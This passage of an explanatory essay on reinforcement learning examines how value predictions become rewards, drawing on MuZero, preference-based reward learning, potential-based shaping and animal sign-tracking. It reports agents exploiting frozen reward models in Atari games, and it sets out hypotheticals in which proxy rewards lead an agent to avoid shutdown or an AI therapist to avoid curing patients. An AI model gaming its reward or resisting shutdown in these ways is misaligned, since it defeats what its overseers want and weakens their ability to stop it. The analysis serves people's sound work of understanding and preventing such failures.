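The two programs also treat endings differently. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the true result. MuZero always uses its network's prediction, and its search can continue past the end. During training it learns that an ended state leads only to itself. The textbook sets the value of the stopped state to 0 by convention, but MuZero has to learn that value and could get it wrong. If the six-step planner predicted a value of 1 for the stopped state at the end of its search, stopping would score 5.53 instead of 5, and the planner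 would stop.

MuZero also has an actor, which influences which actions the search tries. Training adjusts the actor to match the search's choices. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the program still played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the actor alone. If the search had repeatedly chosen to continue because of an outdated value, the actor could learn to continue too, and could keep doing so without the search, just as it could without a critic.

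### Whether a planner pursues value or reward

A planner like this arguably pursues its value function rather than reward. The six-step planner supports this claim because it gives up a guaranteed reward of 5 for a value that its own network estimated. AlphaZero may be an even better example. Chess gives no reward until the game is over, so AlphaZero compares positions using only its network's estimates unless its search reaches the end of the game.

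But the claim is only partly true. MuZero's search also uses predicted rewards, and each further step of planning makes the result depend more on those rewards and less on the stored value. The seven-step planner stops even though it has the same outdated value as the six-step one. A planner that could calculate every future reward would not need a value function.

MuZero scores every imagined future with its current network, and its search gives no credit for changing that network. The planner therefore doesn't select actions to produce high estimates for their own sake.

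The six-step planner fits Turner's view that trained agents needn't pursue reward well, but this doesn't imply that it has a terminal preference for running. Its value for running is high because reward used to follow running, and the designers could make it stop by correcting that one number. A terminal preference for running would require another term in the planner's calculation, such as a separate bonus for each step it stayed on.

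### How planning affects the correction of old values

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) tested how well planning agents respond when a reward changes in only one place. They used a grid with two exits, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. After agents had learned to head for the better exit, the researchers cut its reward from 4 to 1. The agents could experience the change only from a small area around that exit, and they couldn't leave that area without ending the episode. An agent that could work out the consequences would then head for the other exit from most of the grid.

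One study measured how much more training each method needed, weighting each training step by how often the agent still failed to reach the better exit. An agent that recalculated all its values from its model at every step needed none. An agent with the same kind of model that updated only the value of its current state scored about 1,700 steps. Without a model, Sarsa scored about 14,900 and Q-learning about 39,500. In a similar test, in which a car had to climb a hill or stop at the bottom, MuZero's lowest score was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero adapted faster than the agent without a model, but not immediately.

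*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) examined the cause more closely by comparing two planners that differed only in which state's value they updated at each step. The planner that updated randomly chosen states learned to head for the other exit. The one that updated only its current state did not, because while it was near the changed exit it never revised its values for the rest of the grid.

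The second planner did worse than Sarsa. Sarsa kept walking to the old exit and collected 1, whereas the planner mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Its values had been only partly corrected, and the mixture of old and new values led to neither exit. The continue-or-stop example can't produce this result because it has only one running state, but an agent with many running states might dither in the same way.

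Wan and colleagues believe that outdated values are partly responsible for MuZero's slow adaptation. But outdated values can't fully explain why planners in general adapt poorly. PlaNet, another planner in their tests, also adapted poorly, and it doesn't rely on a value function, which is partly why van Seijen and colleagues had chosen to examine it. A planner can also fail to respond to a lost reward because its model is wrong.

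Looking further ahead can also preserve an error in the learned value. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, studied TD-MPC2, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots that plans a few steps and then uses a learned value. They prove that planning H steps reduces an agent's dependence on accurate values by a factor of at least γ^(H−1) compared with a greedy agent, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and seven steps, that factor is about 0.53. This helps explain how TD-MPC2 can perform well despite large errors. Its values were too high by 15 per cent for a one-legged robot learning to stand, by 231 per cent for a trotting dog and by 2,159 per cent for a running humanoid with hands.

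Lin and colleagues use a small example to show why such errors last. A planner starts near two possible endings, and its search finds that one gives a reward of 10, so it always goes there. It overestimates the other ending's value but never visits that ending, so it never corrects the mistake. When it later starts from a place where its search can't reach the good ending, it relies on the mistaken value and chooses badly. A greedy agent would have gone to the overvalued ending at the start and discovered the error.

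The seven-step planner also keeps its stored value for running, 10, even with learning switched on, because it stops immediately and takes no unrewarded steps. The greedy agent continues for 14 steps and ends with an estimate of 4.88. If the designers later shortened the planner's search to six steps to save computing time, it would start choosing to run, and they could not have predicted this from its earlier stopping.

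Planning can also help correct values, because a planner tries actions that the actor alone would not. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested whether TD-MPC2's value network could estimate the value of a much stronger policy's actions. When trained without planning, the network badly underestimated their value and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. Training with a planner that tried many random action sequences partly corrected this. However, these errors were underestimates. If an agent overestimates the value of running, it has to keep running to discover the error.

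*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) proposes a safeguard for planners that use learned values, which is to train several critics and lower the value at the end of a plan when they disagree. This should help in unfamiliar states, where each critic is likely to make a different mistake. It would do little for the six-step planner if all its critics had learned from the same rewarded runs, since each would put the value of running at 10, leaving no disagreement to penalise.

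## Predictions reused as rewards

A prediction can become an end in itself when someone uses it to reward a second agent. Suppose the agent in the continue-or-stop example has learned a value of 10 for running. Its designers copy the 10 into a reward function and train a new agent, which receives 10 for every step it continues and 0 for stopping. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new agent's value for running converges to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

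If the designers then cut the original reward to 0, the first agent gradually unlearns its value of 10. The new agent still receives 10 per step, so its prediction errors stay at 0 and its value for running stays at 100, even with learning on. It therefore meets the behavioural definition of intrinsic motivation. Turner's doubts about whether trained agents want reward apply to this agent too, so "end" here means only that the reward function assigns reward to a state directly.

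### How much value a proxy can contain

Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what people want, contains only a little value. Their proxy mixes true reward and value as (1 − β)r + βV, where β is the degree of conflation. Copying a value outright is the extreme case, in which β is 1 and the proxy is pure value.

They judge policies by average reward per step in a task that never ends, so rescaling the proxy or adding a constant to it doesn't affect which policy is best. The undiscounted return can be infinite in such a task, so V measures how much reward a state leads to above or below the long-run average.

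The three states in their world are in effect a waiting room (reward 0), a halfway point (reward −1) where the agent can stay or move on, and a goal (a large reward, M) that sends the agent back to the waiting room. Each attempt to leave the waiting room succeeds with probability ε (epsilon).

If M = 20 and ε = 1/50, a full cycle lasts 52 steps on average, with 50 in the waiting room and one in each of the other states. The total reward per cycle is 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.365 per step.

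Suppose a proxy gives the halfway point a reward of 1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Completing the cycle then earns a proxy reward of 21/52, or 0.404, per step, while staying at the halfway point earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward falls to −1 per step. Any proxy reward above about 0.39 for the halfway point would have the same effect. This threshold is only 2 per cent of the reward at the goal.

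Conflation easily produces an error of this size because the halfway point is one step from the goal. If we set the waiting room's value to 0, the halfway point has a value of 18.27 and the goal 19.63, even though their true rewards are −1 and 20.

| β | Proxy reward at the halfway point | Proxy average for completing the cycle | Proxy average for staying halfway | True average of the policy the proxy favours |
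|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no conflation) | −1 | 0.365 | −1 | 0.365 |
| 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.384 | −0.04 | 0.365 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.402 | 0.93 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.27 | 0.729 | 18.27 | −1 |

The switch happens at a β of about 0.072. Below that value, the conflation does no harm, and just above it the agent performs as badly as possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small β can make staying halfway the best policy, but only if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With ε fixed at 1/50, raising M lowers the threshold for β only to about 0.02, and with M fixed at 20, reducing ε lowers it only to 0.05. The proof uses generous margins, so for a β of 0.1 it requires M above 900, although 20 is enough in the table.

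They suggest that a task is vulnerable when it has both a highly rewarding state that the agent can't visit often and a valuable state with low reward that it can visit freely. But their theorem covers only the three-state world. They leave a general version for later work and accept that a real learned reward function is unlikely to fit their definition exactly.

### Why people's choices contain forecasts

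Designers sometimes put value into a reward function on purpose, to encourage an agent along the way. Value can also get in unnoticed when a machine learns its reward function from people. In the usual method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The machine then looks for rewards that would explain these choices, assuming that people tend to prefer the clip with more total reward.

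Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that this assumption is often wrong. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip the robot takes two steps toward the treasure, and in the other it takes one step toward the opposite edge of the grid. The one-step clip has the higher total reward, −1 against −2, but most people would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer to the treasure. Someone who believed that a robot leaving one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge might choose the one-step clip.

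To allow for such expectations, they score a clip by its total reward plus the value that the person assigns to its last state:

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

The bootstrapped return of a segment of behavior is the reward within it plus the reward expected afterward. If people choose between segments by comparing bootstrapped returns, but a machine is built to treat their choices as comparisons of reward alone, it has to count the reward they expect later as reward in the segment itself.

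Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analyze pairs of one-move clips that start in the same state. They show that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states directly or indirectly, the learned reward equals the person's value function plus a constant. If the person's values are those of the best policy, β is 1.

In the three-state world, a person compares a clip in which the agent stays at the halfway point with one in which it moves to the goal. The values differ by 1.37, so under the logistic rule, which converts a difference in scores into a probability, the person picks the goal about 80 per cent of the time. The machine learns that the two states' rewards differ by 1.37, when the true difference is 21. A further theorem shows that the best policy under such a reward function earns −1 per step for any M above a small threshold, which is about 1.02 when ε is 1/50. Longer clips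 contain more actual reward, so the machine would learn a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone.

As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy propose that the machine learn a reward function and a value function together. They prove that the learned reward ranks long-run outcomes as the person does if a reward function can represent the person's preferences and the person has a consistent, even if mistaken, picture of how each clip would continue. In chess, for example, the machine could attribute a person's fondness for capturing queens to their belief that doing so helps them win.

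They tested the method on two simulated judges who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and come back on the opposite side, so the two often made different choices. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both judges chose exactly as the method assumed, so the test doesn't show whether real people do.

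Learning was slower when the judges' values were larger relative to their rewards, as with running in the continue-or-stop example. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the final values then cancelled out. For example, a person might compare two three-step clips of a robot running, where it collects cans only in the first. The robot is still running at the end of both clips, so a preference for the first must come from the cans.

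### What went wrong in Atari games

Marklund and colleagues take their main practical examples from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). In that study, agents trained on nine video games without seeing the score, learning instead from an expert's demonstrations and from a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long.

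Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning from new comparisons. The new agents' predicted reward rose while their actual scores collapsed. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. In Private Eye, it kept walking left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding.

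Both cases resemble the halfway point, but they are weaker evidence about human choices than they appear. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) present the ladder as a result of people's choices. But for most comparisons, Ibarz and colleagues used a program that judged clips by the game's score. Their frozen reward models came from the best of several runs, and they appear to have done only one run per game with human judges, so the program probably supplied the labels for those models too.

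If so, the judge had no expectations to pass on, and the value-like rewards must have come from somewhere else. Ibarz and colleagues point to timing, since a comparison of whole clips shows only roughly when a reward arrived, and the reward model can therefore assign reward to the steps just before it. Some of their runs also automatically labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's early attempts, which could lead the model to reward anything an expert does on the way to a goal.

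The runs with human judges support Marklund and colleagues' argument more directly. The judges were contractors told to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but they still rewarded apparent progress. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where agents repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball past and making an easy hit after the restart.

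In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Mistaken labels also contributed to the poor result. This example is the closest to the subject of running and stopping, because people treated survival as good in itself when it mattered only for what the player could still do. People's expectations can also help. In Beamrider, the human judges produced better play than the program did, probably because they rewarded useful steps along the way.

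Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when they froze it. If the model kept learning, judges could rate a bad behavior lower as soon as it became common. A prediction used as a reward can therefore still be corrected, but only by updating the model that produces the reward. Prediction errors in the agent's own value estimates don't update that model.

### When the goal is to stop

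Some tasks end when the agent succeeds, so if a proxy rewards partial progress, the agent can lose future reward by succeeding. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Part of the treatment is resisting a compulsion for a short time and then for longer. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success, it may earn the most reward by continuing to produce short successes, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop.

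They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. If people want an agent to shut itself down and the proxy gives some credit for steps toward shutdown, the agent might stay on to keep collecting that credit.

A small reward for waiting can be enough to keep an agent from stopping. Suppose the true reward is 10 for the step into the stopped state and 0 for everything else. An agent beside its off switch can stop at once, so being there has a value of 10. Suppose the proxy also gives a reward of 2 for each step the agent waits there. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 20 and stopping is worth 10, so the agent waits. Any reward above 1 per step would have the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.1 per step, or 1 per cent of the value of being beside the switch.

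The proxy rewards the agent for being near the switch, and staying on is only a means of remaining there. Marklund and colleagues' description of it as an agent that treats self-preservation as an end in itself therefore doesn't quite fit. If the designers removed the reward for being near the switch, a learning agent would come to press it.

The comparisons people make could more directly lead an agent to value staying on as an end. Suppose judges prefer clips in which a can-collecting robot is still on at the end, because they expect it to collect more cans. A reward model fitted on the assumption that their choices reflect reward alone would assign reward to being on. An agent trained with that model would be rewarded for staying on whether or not any cans were left.

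### Paying for changes in value

Designers can use forecasts to guide an agent without making them goals in themselves. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this leaves the best policies unchanged if Φ is 0 in the stopped state, a result already used for adding constants to rewards.

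The reason is that the added payments cancel along the way. Over three steps, with later payments discounted, they come to:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The last term shrinks toward 0 as the run gets longer, and becomes 0 immediately if the agent stops. This leaves only −Φ₀, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did.

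In the switch example, let Φ be 10 beside the switch. Each step of waiting adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and stopping adds 0 − 10 = −10.

| Extra payment | Wait beside the switch forever | Stop now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| 2 for each step of waiting | 20 | 10 |
| Changes in potential, with Φ = 10 beside the switch | −10 | 0 |

With the potential-based reward, stopping is still better by 10, as it was without any extra reward. Similarly, in the three-state world, which has no discounting, an agent rewarded for changes in value would gain 18.27 on reaching the halfway point, gain nothing by staying there, and lose 19.63 on returning from the goal to the waiting room. Over a full cycle, the changes add up to 0.

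Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, adding a reward for moves between states may change the best policy unless the reward is potential-based. They trace some well-known failures of reward design to rewards that aren't. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle and earned reward for getting closer to a goal. It circled the goal at varying distances and kept collecting the reward without ever arriving. A potential-based reward would have penalized each move away from the goal.

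An agent that receives potential-based payments can also still correct its forecast. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these payments makes the same updates as one that receives no extra payment but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. When the reward for running disappeared, the continue-or-stop agent's estimate fell from 10 to 9.5 and then 9.025. If the agent instead starts at 0, with the same learning rate of 0.5, and receives the potential-based payment with Φ = 10, each step of running adds −1 to its reward. Its estimate then falls to −0.5 and −0.975, always 10 below the estimate it would have had without the payment and with a starting value of 10.

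When designers use a forecast as a potential, they reward the agent for changes in it. The forecast then acts as a first guess, which the agent will revise if it turns out to be wrong. If designers instead add the same forecast to the reward at every step spent in a state, the agent will not revise it, whatever it experiences. A critic that trains an actor through prediction errors also rewards changes in value, so its own errors can cancel over a complete run.

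The cancellation depends on getting the differences exactly right. If the potential equals the true value, the combined reward is the advantage, so the best action gets a reward of 0 and every worse action gets less. Marklund and colleagues report that W. Bradley Knox and colleagues tried rewards of this kind learned from people's choices. The exact advantage would have preserved the best policies, but agents trained on approximations did poorly in tasks with episodes. This can happen when the learned reward for a good action is 0.1 instead of 0, because the agent then gets a small reward for every extra step.

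### Rewards that outlast the person who gave them

In the examples so far, designers trained one system on another's forecasts. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) study an agent that rewards itself using its own forecasts. They want to explain how children keep behaving as their caregivers taught them after the caregivers leave the room.

Their agent moves around a small grid with obstacles. It loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward, and a simulated caregiver gives it 0.4 when it reaches a green square. After 6,000 episodes, the caregiver leaves. An ordinary agent trained with PPO soon stops reaching the square altogether. Unlearning the behaviour is the right response to its rewards, because the agent is still learning and moving forward now only lowers its total reward.

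The modified agent also trains a second network, while the caregiver is present, to predict the caregiver's reward for each action. Its total reward is

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. Once the caregiver has gone, the prediction takes the place of the reward. This agent went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

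The agent could also learn new things from its own predictions. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five obstacles and no caregiver. Agents that kept learning from predicted reward did better than agents with frozen weights, and not significantly worse than agents that still received the real reward. With only ten runs per group, however, the test could have missed a small difference. An agent that can use its predictions to form new habits, rather than only keep its old ones, looks much more like an agent with a goal.

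The second network predicts only the immediate reward, not the return. If it is accurate, its output is 0.4 at the green square and close to zero elsewhere, so β is near 0 and the agent has copied what the caregiver rewarded. A value estimate used as the reward would also have rewarded squares near the green one, and the agent might have lingered there.

Poor predictions caused a similar problem. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent reached the square less often. Sometimes it moved in loops that the network had wrongly learned to reward.

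They also tested a task in which the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached the square, which was possible only if the first agent moved a boulder out of the way. The modified agent kept helping after the caregiver left, while the ordinary one stopped. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might instead reward the agent as soon as it moved the boulder. Unless the agent could work out the purpose of the reward, it would then learn that moving boulders was the goal.

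Whether such an agent responds to a lost reward depends on how the reward disappears. Suppose a caregiver has been rewarding it for running. If the caregiver stays and gives 0, P is still 1, so the agent receives the 0 and can unlearn both the behaviour and the prediction. If the caregiver leaves, the agent keeps rewarding itself for running and gets no new data to correct the prediction. Both outcomes follow from the formula, but Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested only the case where the caregiver leaves.

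They argue that it is sensible for an agent to reward itself this way if it can't plan far enough ahead to work out everything it needs to survive. It can adopt goals that earlier learners found useful, even if those goals no longer closely match the environment's own rewards. An individual can't easily judge how long to keep learning from a caregiver, but they suggest that cultural evolution could settle on a good length over many generations.

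### Rewards shaped by evolution

Biological evolution may have turned predictors into rewards on a much larger scale. An animal can't learn directly from how many descendants it has, because most of them are born too late for that. It needs signals during its life that tend to accompany reproductive success. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, give the example of pain, which makes animals avoid many of the things that damage them. They call the mechanism that evaluates an animal's actions its motivation system, and argue that this system has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

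Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning was possible if natural selection was the only feedback. They simulated populations of artificial organisms and found that evolution and learning together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

The continue-or-stop example can show why selection might favour a reward for running. Suppose a creature produces one offspring if it runs for five steps in a row, and it has 20 attempts in its life. Until it learns which action is better, it continues with probability one half at each step. If its only reward comes with the offspring, it has a 1 in 32 chance of reaching that reward on each attempt, and about 53 per cent of such creatures never reach it. A creature that gets a reward of 1 for every step it runs learns that running is rewarded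 the first time it continues. It will usually have more offspring, so its reward function spreads.

Marklund and colleagues cite Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg, who make the general point that evolved reward functions often assign reward to means as well as ends, because this speeds up learning. Evolutionary biologists use the same idea to explain why the desires for food and play seem to be innate, although both affect reproduction only indirectly.

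In the example, selection favored running because it led to offspring, while the creature's reward function rewards running directly. If running stopped leading to offspring, the creature would still receive a reward of 1 for every step, so its experience would not lower the value it had learned for running. Selection could remove the reward, but only over generations and only if creatures with a different reward function had more offspring.

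## Animals that pursue predicted reward at a cost

In the examples so far, a prediction of reward became an end in itself only after designers, judges or natural selection made it a reward. In some animals, the prediction seems to affect behaviour more directly. These animals approach a signal that food is coming, even if doing so means losing the food.

Psychologists study this by combining two kinds of learning. In Pavlovian conditioning, a signal such as a light precedes a reward that arrives whatever the animal does. In instrumental conditioning, the reward depends on the animal's actions. The two often favour the same behaviour, so researchers have to design experiments where they favour different behaviours to find out which one controls what the animal does.

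### Pigeons that peck away their food

In 1968, Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, on the wall of a pigeon's chamber just before each delivery of grain. The grain came whether or not the pigeon pecked the key, but 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked it within 160 trials, as Lewon and Domjan (2026) recount in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. Pigeons did not reliably peck if the light and the grain came separately or if the grain came before the light.

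A year later, Williams and Williams lit a key for six seconds and then gave the pigeon grain, but a peck at the key turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. Psychologists call this procedure negative automaintenance. All ten birds trained under this rule from the start began to peck, and nine of them persisted. Other birds had first learned to peck when pecking was followed by grain. When the rule changed, they pecked only slightly less, and they were still pecking after more than 1,000 trials.

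Schwartz (1972), in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, tested whether the pigeons pecked because a peck turned off the key light. On trials without a peck, the light had gone off just as the grain arrived, so the birds might have come to find its going off rewarding. Schwartz kept the key lit until the grain was gone, so that darkness now marked the end of a meal. For two of the four birds, a peck also no longer turned off the light. All four kept pecking, on between 47 and 66 per cent of trials, which rules out this explanation.

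Schwartz's lowest rate was still higher than the rates of 10 of the 13 pigeons in the original study. A bird that pecked even once during a trial lost that trial's food, so most of the original birds lost some of their food, but less than half.

Later studies differ on how strong the effect is. Killeen (2003), in *Complex Dynamic Processes in Sign Tracking With an Omission Contingency (Negative Automaintenance)*, found that hungry pigeons kept responding for thousands of trials and tended strongly to persist in either pecking or not pecking. But *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* reports that the omission rule almost eliminated pecking in 12 pigeons, reducing it to an average of 1.3 pecks per minute. Some of those birds had already had more than 160 sessions in which pecking did not cancel the food.

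Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that the key stayed lit after a peck in this last study but went dark in the original. They still attribute the conflict mainly to differences between individual birds. Schwartz's results give them some support, because the two pigeons whose key stayed lit were the ones that pecked most.

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) describes similar failures in other species. Animals that had learned to drop an object into a chute for food later became unable to let go of it. In another experiment, chicks could not learn to run away from food in order to get it. Dogs ran around a curved fence to get food behind it when released far away, but when released close by, they ran straight at the food and failed to reach it.

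### A prediction that favours one action

An ordinary reinforcement learner would soon stop pecking, because pecking earns a reward of 0 and withholding the peck earns 1. Dayan and colleagues asked what would have to change for such a learner to behave like the pigeons.

The simulated pigeon learns v, the average reward that follows the light, and two action values, q(peck) and q(withhold), which approach 0 and 1 respectively. It chooses by applying the softmax rule to each action's advantage, q − v. Subtracting the same v from both action values doesn't change the difference between them, so it doesn't affect the choice.

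Dayan and colleagues then add v itself to the score for pecking. A weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much the prediction counts compared with the advantages:

Score for withholding = (1 − ω)(q(withhold) − v)

Score for pecking = (1 − ω)(q(peck) − v) + ωv

Once the action values have reached 1 and 0, withholding leads by (1 − ω) − ωv. The value v also settles at the fraction of trials on which the pigeon withholds its peck, since those are the trials that bring food. Dayan and colleagues multiply the scores by 5 before applying the softmax rule, which gives these results:

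| Weight on the prediction (ω) | Trials on which the pigeon withholds | Food lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 62% |

All three of the pigeon's estimates are correct in every row. It has learned that pecking earns nothing and that withholding earns food, and its value for the light matches the food it gets. Its mistake lies in how it uses a correct prediction, so more updates would not help. The greedy agent, by contrast, kept running after its reward had gone because its estimate was out of date, and a few more updates would have stopped it.

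The loss is also self-limiting, because if the pigeon pecked on every trial, v would fall to 0 and the extra push toward pecking would vanish. The pigeon would then peck on fewer trials and collect more food, which would restore the push. The behaviour therefore depends on the light still predicting food at least some of the time.

Dayan and colleagues offer the model as an illustration. They chose the value of ω themselves and labelled pecking as the action that receives the bonus, so the model doesn't explain why pigeons peck at lights. They suggest that evolution favoured approaching signs of food because doing so usually leads to food. If withholding a peck received the bonus instead, the bonus would speed up learning.

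In a second simulation, an agent in an 8-by-12 maze is heading for food behind a fence when a light that it associates with food comes on elsewhere. The agent still goes to the food when ω is small, but heads for the light from almost anywhere in the maze when ω is large. At intermediate values, the outcome depends on where the agent starts.

Dayan and colleagues argue that the instrumental and Pavlovian systems value the same things, but that the Pavlovian system has only a few fixed responses, mostly approach and withdrawal. Animals will learn to press a lever that turns on a light associated with food, even if the press brings no food, so instrumental learning values the light too. Dayan and colleagues therefore reject the view that food and the light are two competing goals.

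### Rats that approach the signal

Individual animals differ in how strongly a signal attracts them. In a common experiment, a lever slides into a rat's cage and food then drops into a cup, whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and often lick or gnaw it. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the cup and wait. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food.

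In 2011, Flagel and colleagues measured the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. According to *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns* (2019), the sign-trackers' dopamine response to the lever grew over six training sessions while their response to the food shrank. The goal-trackers' responses to both stayed about the same.

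The sign-trackers' dopamine response shifted from the food to the signal for it, as the monkeys' did in the experiment Pober describes. This shift would be expected if dopamine carried the prediction error of temporal-difference learning, because food that the lever predicts is no longer a surprise. The goal-trackers are harder to explain because they learned the same relationship without the shift. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) treats this as evidence that dopamine makes the cue attractive and doesn't merely encode a prediction. It also cites experiments in which blocking dopamine disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but not of goal-tracking.

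These results are good evidence that an animal can expect a reward without being drawn to the signal for it, but weaker evidence that the two groups hold the same prediction and differ only in how it affects their actions. The 2019 study concluded instead that sign-trackers learn from dopamine prediction errors and goal-trackers in some other way. If so, the groups may also store different kinds of prediction.

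Lesaint and colleagues built a model along these lines with two parts. One plans using a learned model of the task. The other assigns values to features such as the light and the food dish, and favours actions directed at the most valued ones, but gives no such advantage to refraining from an action. The simulated pigeons kept pecking when the second part had a heavy weight, as in the original study, and mostly stopped when it had a light weight, as in the study that found little pecking. But the researchers set the weights by hand to reproduce each result, so the fit doesn't show that the real birds differed in this way.

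### "Wanting" as predicted reward

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the attraction of a signal or a reward its "incentive salience", or "wanting" in quotation marks. They distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of receiving the reward.

*A computational substrate for incentive salience* (McClure, Daw and Montague, 2003) illustrates the distinction with rats that had learned to run down a corridor to a bottle of sugar solution. The rats ran much more slowly when experimenters suppressed their dopamine system, but they drank as much as usual when carried to the bottle. They had apparently lost some of their motivation to seek the sugar but not their taste for it.

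McClure and colleagues propose that incentive salience simply is expected future reward, the quantity that temporal-difference learning estimates. In their model, dopamine carries the prediction error δ and has two jobs. It updates the value estimates, and it also affects the choice being made at that moment. The simulated rat considers a step, works out the prediction error the step would produce, and takes it with probability

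P = 1/(1 + e^(−m(δ − b)))

Here m sets how sharply the probability responds to the error, and b represents a drug that blocks dopamine. When m is 1, a step with an error of 0 has a probability of 0.5 without the drug. If b is 1, the probability falls to 0.27. The rat therefore hesitates more and takes longer to reach the sugar, even though its stored values haven't changed.

The model also explains a slower effect. In an earlier experiment, rats given a low dose of a dopamine blocker ran normally on the first test day. On the second test day, a week later, they ran more and more slowly, much like rats that found no food at the end of the corridor. In the model, a low dose hardly affects any single choice, but it makes every reward seem slightly worse than expected, so the value estimates gradually fall.

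On this account, a prediction of reward motivates the rat because the same signal that corrects the prediction also drives action. McClure and colleagues acknowledge that the drug should then have reduced drinking too, since drinking is also an action. They suggest that drinking may be automatic enough to escape the drug's effect, but their basic model doesn't include this.

### A sudden appetite for salt

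"Wanting" can change without new experience of the reward, so it is not a stored value. In a 2013 experiment by Robinson and Berridge, rats learned to avoid a cue that signalled an unpleasantly salty taste. When the rats were later short of sodium, they approached the cue at once, before tasting the salt again.

This is a problem for a stored value. Suppose the cue has a value of −1 and salt has become worth 1 to the rat. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first taste of salt in the new condition would raise the cue's value to 0, and the second would raise it to 0.5. A learner that stored only this number would have no reason to approach the cue until it had tasted the salt twice, but the rats approached it before tasting any salt in the new condition. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) stresses that such changes occur even in animals that have never been short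 of salt before, so they can't be recalling what salt was like the last time they needed it.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) keeps the stored value but lets the animal's bodily state change it when the cue appears. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces this idea to Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that a food cue attracts a hungry animal more than a full one, just as food tastes better to a hungry animal.

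Multiplying a stored value by the strength of a need would explain why hunger strengthens the pull of a food cue, but it can't explain the result with salt, because −1 multiplied by any positive number is still negative. For a stored value to explain that result, the bodily state must be able to reverse its sign. Alternatively, the rat may have stored what the cue predicts, the taste of salt, and judged afresh how good that would be, which would make it more like a planner than an agent that looks up cached values.

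In either case, McClure and colleagues' proposal needs to change. "Wanting" might still be expected reward, but the expectation must depend on the animal's present needs as well as its past rewards. Berridge (2012), in *From prediction error to incentive salience*, argues more broadly that most computational models have concentrated on learning and neglected motivation.

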